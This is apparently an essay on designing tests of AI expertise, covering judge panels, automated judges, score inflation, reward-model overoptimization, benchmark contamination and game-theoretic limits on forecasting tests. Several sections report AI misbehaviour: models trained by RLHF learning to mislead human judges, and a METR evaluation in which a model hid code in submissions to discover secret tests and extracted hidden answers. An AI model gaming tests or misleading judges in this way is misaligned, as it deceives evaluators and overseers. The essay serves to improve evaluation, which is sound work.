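Taken together, though, the 2,680 verdicts were slightly more accurate than guessing would explain. The advantage came from judges who also saw a solution to each problem. A model had written all the solutions, so their style couldn't reveal who had written the problem. When these judges were at least moderately confident, they were right 53.4% of the time. The professors' problems tended to need longer solutions relative to the length of the question. A statistical model that used this and eight other measurable features was right 67% to 70% of the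 time. The judges had most of the same information but didn't know what to look for.

Rewriting removes easy clues, so judges will probably be less accurate afterwards, and the examiner should use that lower accuracy when calculating how much evidence a pass provides. The examiner should also tell judges which part of an answer to focus on, as First Proof's referees could focus on the hardest step of a proof. This study measured only whether judges could tell professors' problems from a machine's, not whether they could tell good problems from bad ones.

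### A control that the judges should catch

When judges can't tell a machine from a person, either the machine is good or the judges are poor. To separate these explanations, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, included a machine that attentive judges should be able to catch. In 1,023 games, judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes. In some games the machine was ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they could often tell it from a person. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a young, introverted person who used slang.

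Without the ELIZA figure, a sceptic could have blamed careless judges for the whole result. But ELIZA is easy to catch, so catching it shows that a judge is paying attention but is little evidence that the judge would notice a well-read system quoting a real theorem with one word changed. The examiner needs controls that are about as good as the candidate might be.

### What automated judges miss

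Specialists are expensive and slow, so developers often have a language model grade the answers instead. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of such judges with experts. They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 models propose hypotheses about the puzzle each preprint addressed, and sent the hypotheses to that preprint's authors. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

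Three models then rated hypotheses on the same scales. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a middling-to-good mark, and encouraging them to use the extremes barely helped. Bao and colleagues also checked which of two hypotheses each judge preferred. The best of the three models, which could search the web, agreed with the scientist on novelty 43% of the time. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the model often gave both hypotheses the same mark, which can't match a scientist's preference for one of them.

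All three models date from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The scientists' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they were judging ideas about their own papers and were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled theirs. Only one paper's authors rated each hypothesis, so we can't tell from the study how well scientists from different groups would have agreed. If their ratings correlated at only 0.4, a model with a correlation of 0.35 would be nearly as good as a second scientist's opinion.

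Bao and colleagues found that two conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, which is a rough guide to human agreement. They also trained a small model on the scientists' preferences. In biology, it predicted which hypothesis a scientist would prefer 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The model may not be better than a human reviewer, because reviewing a stranger's paper is a different task from rating ideas about one's own. Its success shows that examples from experts can improve an automated judge, but the judge will also learn the experts' biases, such as preferring ideas similar to their own.

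*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports that experts more often favored research questions from published papers, while model judges more often favored a model's questions. The researchers gave models the earlier papers that a published computer-science paper had built on and asked for five research questions. They then compared the best of the five with the published paper's own question. In 50 blind comparisons, two experts and two model judges said which question was less obvious. One expert chose the published paper's question in 78% of the pairs and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%.

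The study reports how often each pair of judges agreed, counting ties as a third possible verdict. The last column of the table shows how often they would be expected to agree if each judge kept the same overall leanings but ignored the questions. For example, one expert gave a particular verdict 78% of the time and the other gave it 56% of the time, so they would both give it in 44% of cases by chance. Chance agreement on the other two verdicts brings the total to 49%.

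| Judges | Agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 60% | 49% |
| First expert and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| First expert and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Second expert and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Second expert and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |

The experts and the models clearly had different leanings. It is much less certain that anyone could identify the less obvious question in a particular pair. The models agreed with the experts only slightly more often than they would by chance, and with 50 pairs, even the experts' lead of 11 points over chance could be luck. An examiner should always report the chance figure alongside the result, because 60% looks respectable on its own.

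The way the examiner presents the answers can also change a model's verdict. Gemini compared the best of five questions from GPT-5.5 with the authors' one question. GPT-5.5's question won on non-obviousness 44.5% of the time when Gemini scored every question separately and 79.3% of the time when it scored them together. GPT-5.5 had the same five attempts in both cases, so the increase must come from the presentation.

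The experts complained that many of the machine-written questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. Gemini's novelty scores had not reflected this. But when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to rate how closely each question was tied to its source, on a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the authors' averaged 0.47. The model could apparently detect the fault when asked about it directly. An examiner who wants to use an automated judge can therefore ask experts what they object to, turn each objection into a separate question for the judge, and check its answers against the experts'.

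### Sounding like an expert and being right

Judges can say whether an answer sounds as if it came from their field, or whether it is correct. A system that has learned from text how experts talk may sound like an expert and still be wrong, so the examiner has to decide which judgment counts.

Imitation games measure how well a candidate passes as someone else, and can reward it for hiding competence. Jones and Bergen found that some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a respondent's ignorance of something a machine would know. The instructions in the Finnish test allowed the model to forget details and dodge questions. That makes sense when the candidate is trying to pass as an ordinary person, but a test of expertise shouldn't reward it. Judges may also mark down a correct answer from an outsider because it uses the wrong words or ignores the field's habits.

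An examiner who has to decide whether to trust a system's research should score correctness. That requires something to check the answer against, such as a known result, a later outcome, or a difficult step the question writer identified in advance. Judges should then say which claims are wrong and why, without guessing who wrote them. Specialists can also be wrong, as Collins was when he marked down the physicists' answers on underground detectors, so two specialists should confirm the reference answer before the test begins.

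The examiner can still ask whether an answer sounds like an expert's, as long as that mark is kept separate from the mark for correctness. A candidate that scores high on sounding expert but low on correctness is the kind most likely to mislead a user, while one with the opposite scores may only need to explain its answers better. The scale in Collins's second test ran from "does not know" to "knows" gravitational-wave physics, so we can't tell from the scale whether the markers were judging how expert an answer sounded or whether it was correct.

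Where nobody knows the right answer, judges can report only whether they find a reply credible, and the examiner should call their verdict that.

### Preparing the panel

The examiner should begin with people who currently work in the exact subfield, because the outside physicists show how quickly judgment gets worse with distance from it. But a job title isn't enough, so each judge should first mark a set of answers whose quality the examiner already knows, mixed in with the others so that no judge can tell which they are.

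These planted answers are most informative if fluency and correctness vary independently. The examiner can collect right answers in polished and clumsy versions, and wrong answers in polished and clumsy versions. Suppose a judge marks ten of each with these results:

| Planted answers | Polished | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | passes 9 of 10 | passes 4 of 10 |
| Wrong | passes 7 of 10 | passes 1 of 10 |

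This judge passes 13 of the 20 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, but 16 of the 20 polished answers and 5 of the 20 clumsy ones. The quality of the writing therefore affects the judge's verdicts more than correctness does, and a system that writes well is likely to pass whether or not it is competent. The wrong answers should contain mistakes that the examiner expects from a good pretender, such as a real theorem with one condition missing.

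Small sets give only a rough measure of a judge's accuracy. If a judge classifies 16 of 20 planted answers correctly, the 95% interval for that judge's accuracy is about 58% to 92%. If ten judges all guess, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will get 15 or more right. The examiner should therefore set the standard for judges in advance and apply it before looking at any of the candidate's marks. Otherwise, it would be easy to dismiss the judges who gave an unwelcome verdict.

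Next, a specialist who won't be marking should question the candidate and the controls. In both of Collins's tests, the judges read finished answers and couldn't ask him anything. A follow-up such as "At what frequency does the stronger laser begin to make things worse?" might have settled whether he could calculate. The specialist should ask each respondent about the same number of follow-ups, without knowing which one is the candidate. The other judges then mark the written record.

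Before the judges read the answers, the examiner rewrites them all in one plain style, including the experts'. A rewriting model can correct a mistake or drop a doubt that the expert had good reason to express, so someone who knows the subject should compare a sample with the originals. The examiner can also ask a few laypeople to guess which answers came from machines. If they do better than chance, some of the original style remains. The examiner must also remove details that identify a writer, such as a colleague's first name.

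Judges should mark alone and give a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason for every answer. The examiner can use the reasons to find verdicts based on style and check whether the result changes when those verdicts are removed. Comparing each judge's confidence ratings with their accuracy on the planted answers shows whether that judge is right more often when more confident.

Combining several judges then makes sense, provided they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Pooling judgments also revealed the faint difference between the professors' problems and GPT-5's. When judges share a false belief, as many in the Finnish test did about colloquial language, adding more of them only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. The examiner can check for this by seeing whether the judges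 tend to get the same planted answers wrong.

Automated judges should go through the same checks, both at the start and whenever the developer changes the judging model. Those that pass can do some of the early marking. Using a different model from the candidate is safer, because the same model may share the candidate's blind spots, although Bao and colleagues warn that different models have been trained on much the same text. If a developer has trained the candidate to score well with these judges, their accuracy on the planted answers will no longer be a reliable guide.

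The final report should give each judge's specialty and accuracy on the planted answers, the agreement between judges alongside the agreement expected by chance, and the number of undecided verdicts. If the judges couldn't tell the known experts from the known pretenders, then however distinguished they are, their verdict on the candidate has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

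## How training against a test wears it out

A probe's likelihood ratio and a judge's accuracy both come from a pilot, so they apply to candidates like those in the pilot. Developers can make these figures out of date by optimizing against the test, which means training, selecting or prompting a system to score better on the test or on tests like it.

### Three things a system can learn

In the design task about air filters, pairs of classrooms share an air duct. A system trained on this task might memorise an answer to that item, and propose filters for both rooms of a pair whenever a question mentions classrooms. It might learn what the judges like, such as a sentence naming the result that would change the recommendation, and add one to every plan whether or not it makes sense. Or it might learn to look for ways a treatment can spread to the untreated group, which would also help with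 a trial of fertiliser on neighbouring fields. All three lessons raise the score, but only the last is competence, and most training probably teaches some of each.

In the earlier example, experts pass a probe 90% of the time and pretenders 10%. If training raises the pretenders' pass rate to 60%, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9 to 1.5, and a pass raises a candidate's chance of being an expert from 20% to only 27%, instead of 69%. The examiner would then need six independent passes on such probes to get more evidence than one pass used to give. The first increases in the pretenders' pass rate weaken the test most, since a rise from 10% to 20% already halves the ratio. A fail loses less of its value, because its ratio goes from 1/9 to 1/4 and it still lowers a 20% chance to about 6%.

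Training can also turn pretenders into experts. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are pretenders, and training gives 50 of them real competence. The pass rate of the original 80 again rises to 60%. But the 30 who are still pretenders pass only 10% of the time, so experts are still 9 times as likely to pass. The examiner now starts with 70 experts in 100 instead of 20.

| | Before training | Training taught the item | Training taught the competence |
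|---|---|---|---|
| Experts among 100 candidates | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Candidates who pass the probe | 26 | 66 | 66 |
| Experts among those who pass | 69% | 27% | 95% |
| Candidates who pass an audit item | 26 | 26 | 66 |

After training, 66 candidates pass in both cases, so the examiner can't tell from the pass rate which case it is. The examiner can tell by using an audit item, which is a fresh question with the same purpose but a different form, such as the fertiliser trial in place of the filters. The last row assumes that experts pass the audit item 90% of the time and pretenders 10%, as with the original probe.

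With a single system, the examiner compares its scores on many old items and many audit items. Often only part of the gain on the old items will carry over to the audit items. If a system goes from 30% to 80% on the old items and from 30% to 50% on the audit items, 20 of the 50 points have carried over. Small gaps take many items to detect, and the examiner needs about 190 of each kind to tell 60% from 50%.

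A system that has learned to please the judges will please them on new questions too, so an audit item won't expose it. The examiner has to compare the judges' approval with something independent of it, such as a known answer, to detect such a system.

### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers call a rise in scores that exceeds the students' real improvement score inflation. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, explain it by comparing two weights for each skill or habit that affects a score. The test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes:

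test weight of element *i* = ∂(score) / ∂(performance on *i*)

An element's inference weight is how much it matters for what people conclude from the score. Nobody can specify these weights exactly, but scores can be inflated wherever an element's inference weight differs from its effect on the score. Many skills that matter never appear on the test, and some habits raise the score even though they don't matter.

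Teachers under pressure can exploit the difference in two ways. They can shift time to the topics that carry the most marks. Students then know those topics better, but the score no longer represents the rest of the subject. Teachers can also coach students in details of the test. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test recommended trying the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 on problems about right-angled triangles, because the answers were generally whole numbers. Marking schemes have a similar effect. One teacher told researchers that only what is in the rubrics gets done.

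Test scores in Texas in the 1990s show how large the inflation can be. Students had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and their scores affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. The state published the questions after each test and wrote very similar ones for the next. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test with no consequences for schools.

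Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on the national one. Black and Hispanic students gained up to 0.49 on the state test and 0.15 on the national one. Less than half of the gain carried over to the national test, and students across the country improved about as much on that test. Some of the improvement in Texas was real, though. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 on the national test, clearly more than students elsewhere, though they gained even more on the state test.

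A few weeks after the state test, Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three other tests in mathematics and science. The schools' average scores on these three tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, but only −0.07 to 0.21 with their averages on the state test. The correlation between the state mathematics test and the other mathematics test was 0.02. The schools were not a representative sample, and with only 20 of them the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.43 to 0.46, but even 0.46 is well below the correlations among the three other tests.

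The national test covers somewhat different material, and students may not try as hard on it. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had praised the state's gains on the national test in the same year. The two studies can both be right, because students can improve while the state test exaggerates their gains, though Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as seemingly contradictory.

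Koretz and Béguin prefer to put audit items inside the high-stakes test, because a separate test may be given too rarely, use a different scale, or get less effort from students. They suggest content audit items, which cover relevant material that the test has been leaving out, and style audit items, which cover the usual material in an unusual form, such as a downward-sloping line if every earlier test had used upward-sloping ones. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had found inflation. The audit items often worked as expected, but biases made inflation harder to detect, so an examiner who finds no gap between scores on the audit items and the usual items can't conclude that there is no inflation.

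### Chasing a stand-in for human judgment

The most direct way for a developer to train against a test is to have a model do the marking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of doing this with reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer and which developers use to train other models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people to supply the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized GPT-3 models against these imperfect copies.

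They did this either by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, or by having the model write *n* answers and keeping the one that the copy scored highest. At first both methods raised the true reward. Later the copy's score went on rising while the true reward fell. These formulas describe the true reward:

best of *n* answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

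Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimized output has moved from the original model's output. For the best of *n* answers, the divergence equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant α determines how much the model gains at first, and β determines how soon the gain fades.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true reward of 0.90. The best of 100 gives 1.18 and the best of 1,000 gives 1.25, almost the peak, but the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Copies with more parameters or more training data did better. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had about the same effect as stopping training early.

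*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model, although a simple quadratic curve in d fits about as well. Longer answers are a well-known way to please a judge, but correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the number of human comparisons affects the curve, so a developer still can't look up how much data would make a given amount of training safe.

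The curve also shows that training against a test can help, up to a point. A developer who sees only the test score can't tell where that point is, because the score keeps rising past it. Finding it takes a second measurement that nobody is optimizing. In these experiments that measurement came from a model, so the constants may differ for human judges.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) went back to using human judges. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a chatbot on people's ratings. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both tasks had an answer key. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had been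 trained this way. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple checks | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

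Correctness barely changed. If we assume that the judges approved 80% of the correct programs both before and after training, then training reduced the likelihood ratio of their approval, as evidence that a program was correct, from 2.7 (0.8/0.296) to 1.7.

After the training, the judges spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more checks of their own, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. One wrong program passed every check its judge had written and only 26.8% of the official ones. The model had never seen these judges' checks, so new judges of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem.

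For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained with the answer key as the reward. Correctness improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people much less often, so the problem was mainly the reward. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the judges were students and freelancers with a few minutes for each answer, so specialists with more time might not be misled as often. But research proposals have no answer key, so a developer training a model to write them can't use the better reward.

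### Two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models can repair software. Its 500 tasks come from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the repair. Three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in August 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

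OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many tasks were faulty from the start. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests, for example, required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. Second, all the leading models OpenAI examined had seen some of the tasks in training. Given hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce wording or code from tasks or their official solutions.

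These two faults make each other worse. About 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, so a system that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and was close to that limit. A system can score above it only by guessing or remembering the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them it recalled, in its written reasoning, the project's release notes, which mention the missing detail. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about the same as the six-month rise in the best score. This doesn't show that memory caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

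OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, a system that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have checks so loose that an incomplete repair passes, so scores can also rise without competence. Both audits began with tasks that looked suspicious, so they may have missed faults in the rest.

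### When the candidate attacks the scoring

A capable system can also raise its score by cheating during the test. In June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

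| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the rows is right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the system's competence, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the system credit for breaking into the test. Leaving out such runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't treat any of the figures as a robust measurement, and it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

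Training on automatically scored tasks can reward this behaviour, because the scoring program rewards an undetected trick as much as a correct solution. An examiner can close the loophole and repeat the affected runs, and should publish the result under each way of counting. Training the system until the cheating disappears is risky, because the system may only learn to hide it. METR says it could become more worried about future models if they showed much less of this behaviour.

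### Wear without training

A test can wear out even if nobody trains on it. A developer with 100 versions of a system, made with different prompts or settings, can test them all and announce the best score. Gao and colleagues give the formula for what to expect when each score is true ability plus independent luck, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution:

expected lead in ability = lead in score × V(ability) / (V(ability) + V(luck))

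V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose that ability varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 4 points, about as much as on a test with 150 questions. On average, the best of the 100 scores will be about 11 points above the mean. Only 4/(4 + 16), or one fifth, of that lead reflects ability. The developer has probably picked a version that is about 2 points better than average, and the other 9 points will disappear on a new test. Choosing that version was reasonable, but its score needs to come from questions that weren't used to choose it.

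Repeated scoring can even leak answers that the examiner has kept secret. Somebody who knows nothing could submit 100 sheets of random answers to a test with 1,000 true-or-false questions and receive a score for each sheet. If they reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, the sheets will be, on average, very slightly better than chance. Answering each question by majority vote among the 100 sheets will then score about 60%. With 400 sheets, the score would be about 69%. On new questions, they would still score about 50%.

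*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a defence for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries to a public ranking. With this defence, the ranking shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is 5 points and the first random sheet scored 50%, fewer than one sheet in a thousand will get a new score, so the guesser learns almost nothing. Blum and Hardt prove guarantees for the method and report that it worked well on real entries from a Kaggle competition.

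The Ladder needs many questions. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number needed to keep the ranking's error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant controls. Halving the error takes eight times as many questions, so if 2,000 kept it within 4 points, keeping it within 2 would take 16,000. A participant with ten accounts raises the number tenfold. Tests of expertise rarely have even a few hundred questions, so their examiners do better to allow one run and report a single total. The Ladder also doesn't protect against a developer who copies the questions.

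### Keeping a test in use

The examiner can start by logging everyone who has seen each item and when, including pilot participants, judges, and every AI service that has received the item, even for a literature search. The log should also record how many versions of a system the developer tested and what feedback came back. A developer learns much more from a mark for each answer than from a total, and more still from the judges' comments. Developers should also state what they trained each system on and how they chose the version that takes the test.

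An examiner should use each item in only one round, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the questions there. Several systems can share a round if they take the test at the same time, as they did in First Proof. An examiner who uses 20 items in each of four rounds a year needs 80 new items a year, plus extras to replace those that fail the pilot. If that is too many, holding fewer rounds is better than reusing items. After a round, the examiner can publish the items so that others can check the marking.

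The examiner should keep some items in a reserve that no developer sees. The examiner writes one batch, pilots it, and chooses the reserve from it at random, so that the reserve is about as hard as the rest. If a system scores much higher on the items in circulation than on the reserve, it has probably been exposed to the circulating items. Reserve items that closely resemble the others won't reveal coaching, so some should test the same competence in a new form. Some should also have known answers, so that the examiner can compare how often the system is right with how often the judges approve its answers. The examiner should use the reserve only for important decisions, either on a copy of the model that runs on the examiner's own computers or through an account that stores nothing, and should then remove the used items from the reserve.

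The examiner should write down the rule for retiring the test before the first candidate takes it. Otherwise developers will want to keep the test if their system passes and will say it is worn out if their system fails. A reasonable rule is to try the test on new pretenders whenever a major model appears, and to retire it when a pass has a likelihood ratio below 3. If experts pass 90% of the time, this happens when more than 30% of pretenders pass. With 20 pretenders, 6 passes are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so the examiner should include enough different pretenders to narrow that range, or set the limit lower. If the items leak, or there is a clear gap in scores between the circulating items and the reserve, the examiner should retire the test without waiting for the next pilot.

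Retiring a test doesn't weaken the evidence from passes before the leak, which is one more reason to record dates. The old items can also serve as a quick first screen, because a candidate that fails questions whose answers are public is unlikely to be an expert.

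## Whether any test can hold against a pretender that prepares for it

An examiner who replaces worn-out questions with new ones assumes that the new ones will catch a prepared pretender, at least for a while. Game theorists have studied a severe version of this problem since the early 1990s. Their pretender knows nothing about the events it has to forecast but knows exactly how the examiner will score the forecasts, and it can usually be almost sure of passing. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued, however, that faking some tests would take more resources than anyone could obtain.

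### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become well calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra first circulated this result in 1991 and review it in *Calibration* (2011). Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that the original paper took seven years to appear, after many rejections on the ground that the result "cannot be true". Hart also proves that a forecaster who uses only the ten forecasts 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% can bring the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 10 percentage points within 1,000 days. Halving the gap takes twice as many different forecasts and 8,000 days.

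Calibration needs less expertise than resolution does, but the weakness of calibration tests extends to a whole class of tests, as Sandroni (2003) showed in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*. The theorem assumes that the test gives its verdict after a fixed number of events, that the candidate knows the test and may randomise, and that a forecaster who states the true probabilities will probably pass, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knows nothing can then pass with the same probability, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

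Suppose the examiner wants truthful experts to pass at least 90% of the time, and the only event to forecast is rain tomorrow. If the test failed a forecast of 50% either when it rained or when it stayed dry, an expert who knew that the chance was 50% would fail at least half the time. The test therefore has to pass a forecast of 50% whatever happens, so a pretender can pass by giving that forecast. The examiner can still fail a forecast of 95% when it stays dry, because this fails a truthful expert only 5% of the time.

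Over 100 days no single forecast is safe, since someone who says 50% every day will look foolish if it rains on 80 of them. The proof replaces the safe forecast with a random plan, and it treats the test as a game between the pretender and a rainmaker who chooses the weather:

1. The rainmaker picks a sequence of wet and dry days, perhaps by lottery. The pretender makes a forecast each day and wins by passing the test.
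2. Suppose the rainmaker had to publish the lottery first. Each day the pretender could work out the chance of rain from the lottery and the weather so far, and announce it. That forecast would be the true probability, so the pretender would pass at least 90% of the time.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which two players with opposite aims can both randomise. If the pretender has a reply to every published lottery that wins 90% of the time, it also has one random plan that wins at least 90% of the time against all of them. It therefore doesn't need to see the lottery.
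4. A particular sequence of weather is just a lottery with one ticket, so the plan works against every sequence.

The third step is valid here because the players can randomise and have only finitely many options. (Sandroni used a later extension of the theorem, since a forecast can be any number from 0 to 1.) The same reasoning can fail elsewhere. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. Randomising matters because a rainmaker can defeat a predictable forecaster by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. If the forecaster chooses at random between forecasts of 45% and 55%, the rainmaker has to choose the weather before knowing which forecast it will be.

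Giving the test more time doesn't help by itself. The game theorist Eran Shmaya proved that a pretender can pass practically any test based on the forecasts made and the outcomes observed, even one with no deadline. Keeping the test secret helps less than one might expect, because, as Foster and Vohra point out, a pretender can treat a secret test as a lottery over tests it knows about, and the theorem applies to the lottery too. But the pretender needs some idea of which tests are likely, because no single plan passes all of them, as Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) note in *A Nonmanipulable Test*.

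### Escapes that change the rules of the test

The examiner can escape the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions, for example by restricting the theories a candidate may hold. In the single-event case, suppose everyone knows that the true chance of rain is either 10% or 90%, and the examiner accepts no other forecast. The test fails a forecast of 90% if it stays dry and a forecast of 10% if it rains. Experts pass 90% of the time. A pretender can guarantee at most a 50% chance of passing, by tossing a coin to choose the forecast, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The second step of the proof no longer works because an equal lottery between a 10% day and a 90% day gives a 50% chance of rain, which nobody may forecast. If the examiner allows that forecast and must pass truthful experts who give it, the theorem protects the pretender again.

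Restricting the allowed theories helps only if the restriction is of the right kind. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) considers theories in which the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. This rules out most ways the weather could behave, yet a pretender can still pass any test with a fixed number of events, because a mixture of such theories is another theory of the same kind and the proof still applies. With unlimited data, Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that the pretender can't be sure of passing.

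A guarantee that a pretender can't be sure of passing is weak, as a simplified version of a test from *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows. The candidate states a theory of the weather, which must give zero probability to every individual endless sequence of days. The examiner picks one sequence, such as rain every day, and works out how long the run must be before the theory gives it a probability below 5%. The theory fails if it rains every day for that long, starting on the first day. A theory that gives rain a 50% chance each day fails after five rainy days, and one that gives it 99% fails after 299. Truthful experts fail less than 5% of the time. A pretender can choose a theory that survives longer, but a long enough run of rain will defeat any theory. But if the first day is dry, everybody passes, including the pretender.

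Olszewski and Sandroni's test uses a theory's predictions about events that did not occur. The candidate must submit a complete theory, which gives a forecast after every possible history. The examiner then marks a set of outcome sequences that is very unlikely under the theory but includes a close match to every possible sequence. The sets for different theories overlap so much that, however a pretender randomizes its choice of theory, some outcomes would lead the test to reject almost any theory it might draw. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that a pretender will probably fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. They also point out that if the world can work in only a finite number of ways, a pretender who knows them all can randomize its theory so that it will almost certainly pass whichever one is true.

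### Comparing the candidate with an expert

A more practical approach is to test the candidate against another forecaster. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) looks at the days on which two forecasters gave a particular pair of different forecasts, such as 40% and 30%. The frequency of rain on those days can't match both. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the other forecaster does. The pretender can pass only if its forecasts eventually stay close to the expert's, and it can't reliably do that without knowing what the expert knows.

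Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have a simpler test, which Feinberg and Stewart describe. The examiner multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. Suppose that for each of 20 yes-or-no events, an expert gives one outcome 80% and a pretender gives it 50%. If 16 of those outcomes occur, the expert's product is about 47 times as large (1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴). The number of events needed for a reliable verdict doesn't depend on the pretender's strategy, which is an advantage over tests that may have to run indefinitely.

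Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test requires one of the two forecasters to be an expert, since it will also pick a winner between two pretenders. A stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test usually fails all but one of a group of pretenders, but it also fails some experts. Pretenders that coordinate their random choices can still act as a single forecaster and pass together. Language models trained on much the same text may give similar answers without any coordination, so comparing several of them with one another isn't a safe substitute for comparing the candidate with a known expert. The examiner must also keep the expert's forecasts from the candidate. Hart mentions a method that is guaranteed to beat another forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration error, so a pretender that could see a badly calibrated expert's forecasts might even outscore the expert.

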